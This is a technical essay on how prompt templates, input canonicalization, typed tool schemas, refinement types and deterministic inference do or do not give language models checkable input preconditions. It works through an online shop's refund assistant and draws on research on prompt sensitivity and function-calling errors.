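# Structured interfaces and input canonicalization for language models: how far they restore checkable preconditions

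## What is a checkable precondition, and why do language models lack one?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build these models into larger systems where the output triggers actions such as database searches, bookings, or payments. A structured interface is ordinary code around the model that restricts what input reaches it and what form its reply can take. One such restriction is input canonicalization, which rewrites different wordings of a request into a single standard form before anything acts on them. Developers also use fixed prompt templates, typed fields for the reply, decoders that block ill-formed output during generation, and voting among the outputs from several prompts.

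In conventional software, most components work correctly only on some inputs, and programmers can state which ones, so other code can check an input before sending it in. A language model accepts any text, but nobody has a comparable statement of which texts it handles correctly.

### Preconditions and contracts

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed writing claims about programs as triples, {P} C {Q}. C is a piece of code. P, the precondition, is a condition on the program's state before C runs, and Q, the postcondition or guarantee, is a condition on the state afterwards. The triple means that if P holds when C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds. It doesn't cover runs that start with P false.

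A square-root function is the plain case:

{x ≥ 0} r := sqrt(x) {r ≥ 0 and |r² − x| ≤ e}

Here e is a small allowance for rounding. Given 9, the function must return a value very close to 3. Given −4, it may crash, return an error code or return nonsense, and the triple is still true.

Design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s, uses this notation to assign responsibilities. As Zech and David (2026) describe it in *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services*, the caller must satisfy the precondition, the supplier must establish the postcondition, and any violation can be attributed to whichever one failed. If a program passes −4 to the square-root function, the bug is in the calling code, but if it passes 9 and gets back 5, the bug is in the function.

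The assume-guarantee contract is a more general form, a pair (A, G) of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that hold when the assumptions do. Zech and David define it with sets. A behaviour is one complete run of a component, with its inputs and outputs. Let I be all the behaviours that an implementation can exhibit, and let A and G also stand for the behaviours that meet the assumptions and the guarantees. The implementation satisfies the contract when

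I ∩ A ⊆ G

which means that every run that meets the assumptions also meets the guarantees. Their example is a service that forecasts a building's energy use. It assumes occupancy readings at most 5 minutes old and at least 90% complete over a quarter of an hour, and weather data at most 15 minutes old. It guarantees a forecast accuracy of at least 0.95. Each assumption is a computable predicate, so a monitoring program can evaluate it on live data. Writing the contract down doesn't make it true, of course. Whether fresh data really is enough for 95% accuracy is a fact about the forecasting model, and someone has to prove it or test it.

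Contracts can also be chained, so that one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's precondition. An absolute-value function always returns a number that is zero or greater, so its output can go to a square-root function without a check. Limits on a language model's output are relevant to input conditions because the reply is the input to whatever code acts on it. A designer who constrains the output has established part of that code's precondition, even if the model's own precondition is still unspecified.

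### A refund assistant

An online shop might use a language model as a support assistant. When a customer asks for a refund, the model should produce a call to a payment function with the order number, amount and reason. For example, "Order 58213, the kettle arrived cracked, I'd like my $34 back" should lead to refund(58213, 34.00, damaged).

The payment function is ordinary software, and its contract is easy to write. The order must exist and belong to the customer who is logged in. The amount must be positive and no larger than what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds. The reason must be on the shop's list. If these conditions hold, the function refunds the money once and records the reason. A program can check every clause of this contract by looking things up.

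The model's share is harder. It should guarantee that the call carries the order, amount and reason the customer meant, and that no call is made if the customer wasn't asking for a refund. The payment function cannot verify this from its database, because if the customer has two orders, a $34 refund on the wrong one can pass every lookup. So the designer wants a condition on the incoming message that makes the model's guarantee hold.

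Models make errors of this kind in tests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which the model issues refunds, changes bookings and processes cancellations. Recent frontier models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation across all models, according to the language model the researchers used as a judge.

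### Three tests, and two candidates that fail

A call site is the place in a program that sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. A precondition is useful there only if it is decidable, sufficient, and broad. It is decidable if a program can evaluate it from the input before the call, sufficient if the guarantee follows whenever the precondition holds, and broad if it admits most of the inputs that people have good reason to send. We call a precondition crisp if it is decidable and sufficient, even if it is not broad.

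For the square root, the condition x ≥ 0 is decidable, sufficient and broad. "x is a number" is decidable and broad but not sufficient, because −4 is a number. "x equals 9" is decidable and sufficient but excludes nearly every input. "This call will return the right answer" is sufficient by definition, but checking it generally requires making the call. A shop needs to accept many different messages, but the formal theory has a weaker test of breadth. Zech and David require only that at least one behaviour meet the assumptions. Without that requirement, any implementation would satisfy a contract with impossible assumptions.

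For the refund assistant, requiring valid text is a checkable precondition but not a sufficient one. A program can check the encoding and length, and the requirement excludes no customer, but "Refund pls" is valid text and names no order. The designer could also require an order number and an amount, but "not 58213, the other one, and it was more than $34" contains both without identifying the order or the amount to refund.

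A human clerk would probably want a different condition, that the request is clear and in scope. This condition is not decidable, because no ordinary program can determine from a string of characters whether a request is clear. The developer could use a second language model to judge clarity, but that model would take the same free text as input and would also lack a crisp precondition.

It might help to predict directly whether a given model will answer a particular wording correctly, instead of judging whether the wording is clear. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this prediction as a research task and provides a dataset of prompts and slight variations on them. It reports that language models can reword a prompt but cannot assess which rewordings will work best.

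There is a further problem with "clear and in scope", which would remain even if a perfect judge of clarity existed. Take two messages that are equally clear and mean the same thing. The condition is true of both. If the model handles one correctly and mishandles the other, the condition was not sufficient. The same goes for any condition on meaning alone, since such a condition cannot separate the two messages. So every pair of equivalent wordings on which a model gives one right and one wrong answer is a counterexample, and the frequency of such pairs is something researchers can measure. (A designer can retreat to a guarantee about how often the result is right, which calls for a probabilistic contract.)

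### The first large measurements

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's output or accuracy when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but the task does not. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of layout in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar of prompt formats that covers the separator after a label such as "Passage" or "Answer", the spacing between fields, the capitalization of labels and the numbering of options. Two formats from this grammar can differ only in features that no human reader would care about. For a given task and set of formats, the spread is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst.

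Running every format on every example takes too much compute, so the tool FormatSpread works within a fixed budget. It uses half the budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. At each step, it tests more examples on whichever format currently looks like a contender.

The median spread across models and settings was 7.5 percentage points on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with only ten random formats per task. One task in five had a spread of at least 15 points in every configuration of LLaMA-2, Meta's open model family. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had the largest spread, at 76 points. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not remove the effect.

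Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model correlates only weakly with its performance on another. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 beat the other by two points or more under one format, the order reversed by at least as much under another format about 14% of the time. A format requirement would therefore have to name the model, and anyone who replaced the model would have to test the formats again.

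Changes in wording produced gaps of similar size. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reviewing this older literature, cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9% with the worst.

### Is it the models or the scoring?

These figures depend on how the researchers scored answers. FormatSpread's main results come from ranking the permitted answers by the probability the model assigned to each. Other studies look for the answer in one expected place in the reply. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such rigid scoring creates much of the reported sensitivity, because a model can give a correct answer in a form the scorer doesn't recognize.

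One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a language model that compared each reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under rigid rule-based scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average rank correlation between templates, which measures how similar the ranking of the four open models is from one template to another, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The two scoring methods gave similar results on a mathematics benchmark where the rule-based scorer could already recognize equivalent expressions, so the problem seems to be rigid matching rather than rule-based scoring in general.

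This is strong evidence about benchmarks, and it should lower estimates of how badly models misread reformatted questions. It is less reassuring when a program has to act on the model's output, because a payment function is as rigid as any of those scorers. If the model writes "thirty-four dollars, order 58213" where the code expects two fields, the refund fails even though the answer is right. In a program that parses free text, the mismatch that Hua and colleagues call an artifact of evaluation is an ordinary bug, and constraining the form of the output is one way to fix it.

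Hua and colleagues' own data also show instability that better scoring doesn't remove. Human annotators graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 templates. For 86% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other seven questions, correctness changed with the template, even though the model's overall accuracy on the benchmark had barely changed. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions sampled from all six benchmarks, and for 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues read these as high rates of agreement, which is fair for ranking models. For a precondition, though, the remaining 27% of questions across the benchmarks matter, because on those the model's correctness depended on the template.

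Both findings can be true because gains on some questions can offset losses on others in an average. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings, the number it gets right under only one wording could be as low as 0 or as high as 40.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, set out to measure this hidden part. They generated several paraphrases of each question, discarded those too close to the original wording, and kept only those that passed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. Human annotators then confirmed the equivalence for 92% to 98% of a sample of about 1,250 pairs. Thirteen models answered every version with sampling randomness switched off, and the same grading applied to all versions. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points. Yet on as many as 47% of the questions, depending on model and benchmark,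 at least two versions received different grades. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models in the set, look like this:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Change in average accuracy over all wordings | Questions with conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | −0.9 points | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | −2.6 points | 21.0% |
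| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.0% | −4.3 points | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | −3.9 points | 7.7% |

The last column overstates the danger because more paraphrases mean more chances for a conflict. On the two factual benchmarks, it also includes switches between a wrong answer and a refusal. But the arithmetic row is hard to dismiss, because the questions are easy and the model is right 94% of the time, yet on about one question in seven a harmless rewording changes whether it is right.

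Faghih and colleagues also define strict accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every wording. The models scored lower on strict accuracy than on ordinary accuracy, though the gap was smaller for stronger models. Of the measures in this literature, strict accuracy comes closest to what a precondition on meaning requires.

### Newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Evidence on later models is more mixed, and the best of it is quite favourable.

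Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models (models that generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering) on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Each model was tested with three prompts: a bare question, one that assigned an expert persona and a method, and one that demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Statistical tests put the differences between prompts within 2 points. Accuracy this high also limits how many individual answers can switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes. A model that errs on 1.2% of questions under one prompt and 1.4% under another can switch on at most 2.6% of them. The two small models in the study scored around 60%, and Ku could not establish that their accuracy was equivalent across prompts.

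In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) found the same association across 132,000 prompts to one model, Qwen-plus. When an instruction's average score was higher, its scores varied less between wordings. This is probably partly because scores near the top of a scale have little room to move. Some of the variants also added ambiguity or typing errors, so they did not keep the task the same.

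Ku varied only the instruction around the question, and FormatSpread and *Flaw or Artifact?* likewise left the question unchanged. In the refund assistant, the shop writes that surrounding text and can keep it fixed, but the customer writes the message. The closest test of variation in the customer's message is by Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three released in April and May 2026. They rewrote each task five times in the style of real users, with abbreviations, fragments and typos, and divided accuracy on the rewrites by accuracy on the originals. Models still differed substantially on this ratio, and the latest ones generally improved only modestly. The τ-bench part used only 26 tasks. The ratio also compares averages, so it misses changes that cancel out.

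In the same study, most models did nearly as well as before when the researchers renamed data fields and changed date formats in the models' tools. In 2023, a change in layout alone could ruin a result. The two studies altered different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that wording is now a bigger concern than layout.

Cancellation also weakens some reassuring results. Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, report that 24 older models behaved mostly invariantly across four versions of a set of logic questions. Their statistical test detects an imbalance between answers that improve and answers that get worse, so it would miss equal numbers of each, and many of the models scored close to the baseline anyway. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), four models showed no reliable shift across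 262 reworded scenarios in how often they attended first to the living subject. This is also an overall rate, and the paper limits its claim to the rewrites it tested. Studies that count individual answers keep finding changes. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue slides and detected no loss of accuracy under paraphrase, although 8% to 23% of the answers changed.

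It is uncertain whether general progress in language models will shrink the problem. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that sensitivity falls as models within a family get larger, that instruction tuning nearly always reduces it, and that a single worked example in the prompt reduces it a lot. Extra reasoning has a less consistent effect. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's performance against a written instruction, and finds that turning reasoning on made GPT-5.1 more stable under paraphrase but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less stable. Developers can also train models specifically to ignore differences in wording.

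Turning off sampling randomness does not solve the problem, because a model that gives the same answer each time to one prompt may still answer a reworded prompt differently. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that gave highly stable lists of genes when the researchers repeated one prompt, but different lists when they used a second prompt with nearly the same meaning. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference may be legitimate.

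A fixed reply format also does not determine the reply's content. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. The researchers then reworded the system prompt three times, keeping the model and the response schema (the machine-readable description of the fields a reply must contain) the same. Between 11% and 16% of the labels differed from the originals. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but the schema could not have prevented any of them because it permitted both labels.

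## What does a fixed template settle?

A shop can use a template to keep its own part of the prompt fixed. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines a prompt template as a function with one or more variables, which becomes a prompt when text or other media replace the variables. The marked places in the fixed text are called slots.

Suppose the shop replaces its message box with a form. The customer clicks on an order and picks a reason from a menu. The order number and the amount go straight from the order page to the payment function. The model only has to choose between a full refund, a return first and a review by staff, and write a short reply. The template might read:

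*A {tier} customer wants a refund for an item from {product group}. Reason: {reason}. Choose "refund", "return first" or "review", and write a short reply for {locale}.*

A designer can now split the condition on the input into parts. Let T be the template, and let Dᵢ be the set of values that the designer allows in slot i. A prompt p is acceptable when

p = T(v₁, …, vₙ), with v₁ ∈ D₁, …, vₙ ∈ Dₙ

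A program can compare the fixed text in a prompt with an approved copy, character by character. This catches any stray edit, including the changes in spacing and capitalization that Sclar and colleagues found mattered so much in older models. It doesn't show that the approved text is any good, because even the worst format in their study would pass if it were the approved copy.

A designer who finds better wording for a template has to add it only once. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) took 15 filled-in prompts that asked for JSON and added a sentence telling the model to provide no other text. The share of outputs containing only the JSON rose from 40% to 100% for Llama 3 70B and from 87% to 100% for GPT-4o. The test was small, and both models are old. The researchers also accepted replies that wrapped the JSON in code-block marks, which a strict parser would reject.

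### Three kinds of slot

What a program can check about a slot depends on the values the slot accepts.

| Kind of slot | Example | Check before the call | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed values | Reason for the refund | The value is on the list | 4 |
| Bounded values | Price, from $0.01 to $500.00 | The value is a number in range, in whole cents | 50,000 |
| Free text | "Details", 200 characters | Length and character set | More than 10³⁹⁵ |

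The last count assumes the 95 printable characters of plain English text. A price slot has too many values to check one by one, but its range is still an exact condition, and a designer can test the two ends and a sample from between them. A free-text slot has no equivalent range, because sentences have no order that would let a designer test the ends and trust the middle.

Slots that hold free text are common in practice. Mao and colleagues sorted the slots in 2,163 templates from open-source applications, using prompts collected up to January 2024. About 51% of the templates had a slot for the main content, such as a document or a piece of code. About 25% had one for a user's question, and 20% had one for background such as the chat history. Short values such as a language or a username appeared in 43%. (A template can have several slots, so the figures overlap. A language model did most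 of the sorting, and it was right on 81% of a sample of 80, so they are also rough.)

Current developer documentation treats templates similarly. Anthropic's *Prompting tools* describes them as a combination of fixed and variable parts. An earlier version of the page listed user inputs, retrieved documents, account history and tool call results as examples of variable content. Most of these are free text or can contain it.

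### 720 prompts, and then one more slot

The shop's form has only listed slots. If there are 12 product groups, 4 reasons, 3 customer tiers and 5 locales, the template can produce

12 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 720

different prompts. A short program can print them all, and at ten seconds each a person could read the whole list in two hours.

The list removes the difficulty with preconditions on meaning. Two customers with cracked kettles who pick the same reason and share a tier and a locale now produce the same prompt, whatever words they would have used. Someone can also run the model on all 720 cases, and a later section covers what conclusions such a test supports. The precondition is clearly defined because the designer has narrowed the inputs so much that the shop could replace the model with a lookup table containing one staff-approved reply for each prompt.

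The checks still don't show that the values are true. A program can look up the customer's tier and the product group in the shop's database, but only the customer knows whether the kettle arrived cracked.

Now the shop adds an optional "details" box to the form and a matching slot to the template. Each of the 720 prompts becomes a family of more than 10³⁹⁵ prompts, too many to list. The program can still check the fixed text, the four listed values and the length of the new text. But the customer may write "sorry, wrong menu, it never arrived", which contradicts the reason in the listed slot, and the decision then depends on which one the model uses. Another customer may say the same thing in other words and get a different decision. The text may also imitate the template's instructions, which is why designers use reserved delimiters to mark where a slot begins and ends.

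So a single free-text slot brings back the original problem for the whole prompt, however tightly the designer controls the rest. The shop can keep its list if it stores the details for staff to read and leaves them out of the prompt the model uses to decide on refunds, but then the model can't use any information in those details.

### What else has to stay the same

Even a list of 720 tested prompts is useful only if the model still behaves as it did in the tests, which depends on several things outside the template.

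A fixed template does not settle the model version. Developers call a hosted model by name, and the model behind that name can change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), "chat-latest" points to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI regularly updates the model it points to. In a copy of its API reference from October 2025, hosted by Apidog, OpenAI advises developers to pin a specific version and run their own evaluations. It also classes changes in how a model responds to prompts between dated versions as backwards-compatible. That is reasonable from the provider's side, since existing programs still run, but such a change is a breaking one for developers who tested their prompts on the old version.

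The system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's request, matters too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that in April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. While investigating user complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop from the added line for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

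The same investigation found two other causes. Anthropic had lowered the default for how long the model reasons before it answers, and a bug was discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. In all three cases, a user who typed the same request as before could get worse results. None of the changes affected programs that called the models directly through Anthropic's API, which is a good argument for controlling as many of these layers as possible.

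### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Sampling settings also need to stay fixed. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving program picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time.

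*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the same prompt often doesn't produce the same reply. They sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

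The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Rounding can differ between runs of a language model because the batch varies, according to He and colleagues. Many people blame the order in which a graphics processor's parallel cores finish, but He and colleagues argue that the usual routines give identical results whenever they run on identical batches. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests affects how the routines divide up their sums. The calculations for the shop's prompt may therefore be rounded slightly differently when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference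 can reverse their order, and everything the model generates afterwards depends on which token it picks.

The fix is to write batch-invariant kernels, which are routines that add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. The three operations that need this change are normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens). In attention, an ordinary kernel may split 1,000 stored tokens into four chunks of 250 one time and into a different number of chunks another time. The new kernel fixes the chunk size instead, so it always makes three chunks of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

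Making output repeatable slows generation. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds by default and 42 seconds with the better of two versions of the fix, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after adding the kernels to SGLang, a program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) argues against this approach because a single request that needs repeatability forces its whole batch through the slower kernels, and reports that throughput fell 56% when this happened. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), LLM-42's alternative is to generate text the fast way, check the result and roll back when it differs from the reproducible one.

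A designer can make a reply repeatable at temperatures above 0 by combining batch-invariant kernels with a fixed seed, the starting number for the random-number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates two sources of variation. The seed makes the random picks repeatable, while batch-invariant serving deals with the numerical differences. *Batch Invariance*, a page in the documentation for vLLM, another serving program, shows how to do this with one setting and a seed, but it labels the feature as beta and lists the supported hardware and models. The hardware and software versions also need to stay fixed, since the same calculation can give a different result on a different processor or with a different library.

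All of this is available to someone who runs the model on their own servers. API customers have no access to the provider's kernels, and often the most they can do is watch for changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points to two fields in OpenAI's API for this, a seed and a "system fingerprint".

How much the remaining variation matters depends on how close the decision is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities, using several processors and models. It was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that a clear case on the refund form will almost always get the same decision, but a case where "refund" and "review" are about equally probable may not. Staff should probably see those close cases anyway.

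### A template belongs to a model

A template that works well with one model can work poorly with another, and changing the template can make a model perform worse, especially if the model was trained on one wording. Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025), in *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, tested template changes on a narrow task. A model is given some values from a table column, such as "London, Boston, Seattle", and has to pick the right label, such as "Location", from a list. They trained models on prompts from one template, then tested them on that template and two others, a clean paraphrase and a deliberately rambling version with phrases like "I mean if you want to".

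Using 2% of the training data from a collection of web tables, the researchers trained a small set of weights added to FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on one template. The model scored 0.712 on that template, 0.657 on the paraphrase and 0.591 on the rambling version. These scores are weighted F1, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1. When the researchers retrained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on a single template, using a second dataset, its score fell by an average of 58 points on the other two templates.

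Training on three templates instead of one narrowed these gaps considerably, and a later section compares that approach with keeping the interface fixed. But when the FLAN models were trained on equal numbers of prompts, the ones trained on a single template scored best on that template. A team that never changes its wording might therefore prefer a single-template model, even though it is more fragile.

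These are small models trained for one job, and current general-purpose models are much less sensitive to layout. Even so, Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and restricts changes meant for one model to that model. It is also hard to guess which edits are safe. The fully retrained Llama model did slightly worse on the clean paraphrase than on the rambling prompt, so tidying the template's wording could have lowered performance more than filling it with noise.

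## What can a typed tool schema check, and what depends on meaning?

A template narrows what the shop sends to the model, and function calling (or tool use) narrows what comes back. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, define function calling as a model's ability to invoke external functions in response to a user's request. The model doesn't run anything itself, though. It writes the call out as text, and an ordinary program decides whether to carry it out:

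1. The program sends the model the conversation and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a schema for its arguments.
2. The model replies with ordinary text, or with the name of a tool and a set of arguments.
3. The program reads the arguments, validates them, and either runs the function or rejects the call.
4. The program sends the result or an error message back to the model, which then answers the user or makes another call.

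The refund assistant's tool might look like this:

```
name:         refund
description:  Refund an order to the customer's card
arguments:    order    integer, required
              amount   number, above 0 and at most 500, required
              reason   one of: damaged, late, wrong item, never arrived; required
```

The customer's message is still free text, but the payment function now receives three fields that a program can check.

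The program also has to run the call before the model reports a result. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 469 runs of proprietary models in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and its final answer in a single output. The program gave priority to the final answer and ended the run, so a customer would get the result the model had predicted. The program's design partly caused the problem. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this program and in 93.5% with its native function-calling format.

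### Seven conditions on one refund

Suppose the model calls the refund tool with order 58213, $34.00 and "damaged". For the refund to be right, the call has to meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | A call that breaks it | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The call parses | A bracket is missing | A parser |
| The types match | The amount is "thirty-four dollars" | The schema |
| The values are in range or on the list | The amount is −34 | The schema |
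| The fields agree with each other | The parcel never arrived, but the customer must send it back first | The schema for simple rules, code for arithmetic |
| The order exists and belongs to this customer | Two digits of the order number have changed places | Code with access to the shop's records |
| The customer asked for this refund | The call names the customer's other order | Judgment |
| The refund is right under the shop's policy | The customer dropped the kettle | Code for deadlines and limits, judgment for the rest |

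Checks on form are easy to write. The rule-based validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks that the tool exists, the argument names match the declared ones, no required argument is missing and every value has the right type. Such checks catch real mistakes. In the travel tasks of *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), Llama models broke the schema in 33% to 49% of parseable calls, typically by giving a place name where the tool required latitude and longitude. The rate for the Ministral 3 models was between 3% and 7.4%.

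The row about fields that agree assumes an extra yes/no field for "return first". JSON Schema, the usual language for tool schemas, can express an if-then rule such as "if the reason is *never arrived*, then *return first* must be false". It has no standard way to compare two numbers in the same call, so checking that the refund equals the item price plus shipping takes a line of ordinary code.

The program can check the shop's records to see whether the order belongs to the customer, but it should do this lookup and the payment in a single database transaction. Otherwise two chats opened at the same moment could both pass the check and each refund the same kettle.

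No record shows which order the customer meant. A staff member can judge from the message, or a second model can try if it has the right information. *Gecko* (2026), a simulation environment for agents that call tools, uses a language model as a semantic validator after the type checks. The validator looks for values outside a sensible range, wrong date formats and overlapping fields, such as a "large pizza" with a separate size field. Its main inputs are the call and the schema, so it can judge whether a refund call is plausible but not whether the customer asked for it. Its prompt also includes an instruction to count an argument as valid when in doubt. Some of its checks, such as whether an hour is between 0 and 12, don't need a model because a schema can do them exactly.

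Software can check one part of the policy condition, "within 30 days of delivery", by comparing dates. But a person has to judge from a photograph whether the courier or the customer caused a crack, and sometimes nobody can tell.

### Refinement types

Programming-language theory has a precise way to attach such conditions to data. A refinement type is an ordinary type together with a logical condition that every value must satisfy:

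Amount = { a : number | 0 < a ≤ 500 }

The plain type "number" excludes "thirty-four dollars". The refined type also excludes −34 and 5,000. A condition can also refer to other values:

Refund = { (o, a) | owner(o) = c and 0 < a ≤ paid(o) − refunded(o) }

Here c is the logged-in customer, o is the order and a is the amount. This line covers most of the payment function's contract.

In a language with refinement types, a checker tries to prove before the program runs that every value will meet its condition. If a function doubles a positive amount, the checker can prove that the result is positive. It can't do this for a value that comes from a language model, because it has no formula for what the model will write and no access to future orders. So the program checks the condition when each call arrives. Once a call has passed, later code can rely on the condition as it would in any other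 program, provided the records haven't changed since the check.

Refinement types can only check conditions that a program can compute. A clause such as meant(m, o), for "the writer of message m meant order o", would look as formal as any other, but checking it would require a function that can interpret free text.

### Can a richer schema capture the meaning?

One optimistic argument is that a designer can keep adding detail to a schema until every valid call is also the right one. Sharma and Mehta (2025) make a related schema-first argument in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*. They argue that accuracy in tool use depends more on correct arguments and strict schema adherence than on model size, and that small models with explicit schemas and good validators often match larger ones.

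This approach works well for the refund assistant. The program can build a fresh schema for each chat that lists only this customer's refundable orders, say 58213 and 58377, instead of accepting any integer as an order number. Checking that an order is on the list then also checks ownership and the 30-day deadline. If the shop gives only full refunds, the designer can delete the amount field and have the program look up the price, so the model can't enter a wrong amount. In both cases the designer replaces a condition about meaning with one about form, which works because the shop's records already contain the answer.

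A schema check, however rich, can't verify what the customer meant, because it computes some function V(c, r) of only the call c and the shop's records r. Suppose 58213 is a kettle, 58377 is a toaster, and each cost $34. One message says the kettle arrived cracked, and another, from the same customer with the same records, says the toaster did. If the model requests a refund for the kettle both times, c and r are identical, so V must accept both calls or reject both, although only the first is correct.

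To tell them apart, the check has to use the message as well. A program could look for the word "kettle", but that would fail on a message like "the kettle is fine, it's the other thing". The shop could also show the customer the proposed refund and ask for a click. A program can check that the customer clicked, although people do click without reading.

A tighter schema can even hide an error. Suppose the customer asks about order 57002, which is past the deadline. With a plain integer field, the model would probably copy the number into the call, and the lookup would reject it. If the schema instead lists two permitted orders, a model that makes a call anyway has to name one of them, and every check will pass. To prevent this, the list needs a "none of these" option.

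Changing the shape of a schema can also lead a model to make invalid calls even when its intent is clear. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) put the same actions behind differently shaped schemas and scored each run twice, once with invalid calls rejected and once with each invalid call carried out as the action it evidently stood for. With the tools merged into one, the gap between the two scores was 69 percentage points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and between 15 and 38 points for three other Qwen models. This was usually because the model called an original tool by its old name, so the call had the right meaning but the wrong form. In a few cases, rejecting the call and letting the model try again did better than lenient execution, by as much as 13 points. Still, a designer who packs more meaning into a schema should expect to reject more good calls, at least with models of this size.

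### How often is a valid call wrong?

Sharma and Mehta define the executable-call rate as the share of calls that satisfy the schema, and argument exactness as whether a call matches the expected one. The difference between the two shows how much a schema does not check.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, sorted the errors of 18 open-weight models on 750 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. The leaderboard's checker compares the function name and arguments with accepted answers, without running the call. Wrong values of the right type made up 3.2% to 9.5% of all responses, depending on the model. For five of the models, the table separates the errors a schema can catch (syntax errors, wrong types, missing arguments and invented names) from those it can't (wrong values and calls that the task didn't need).

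| Model | Correct | Errors a schema can catch | Errors that can pass a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-70B | 91.2% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85.6% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Falcon3-7B | 84.0% | 5.6% | 10.4% |

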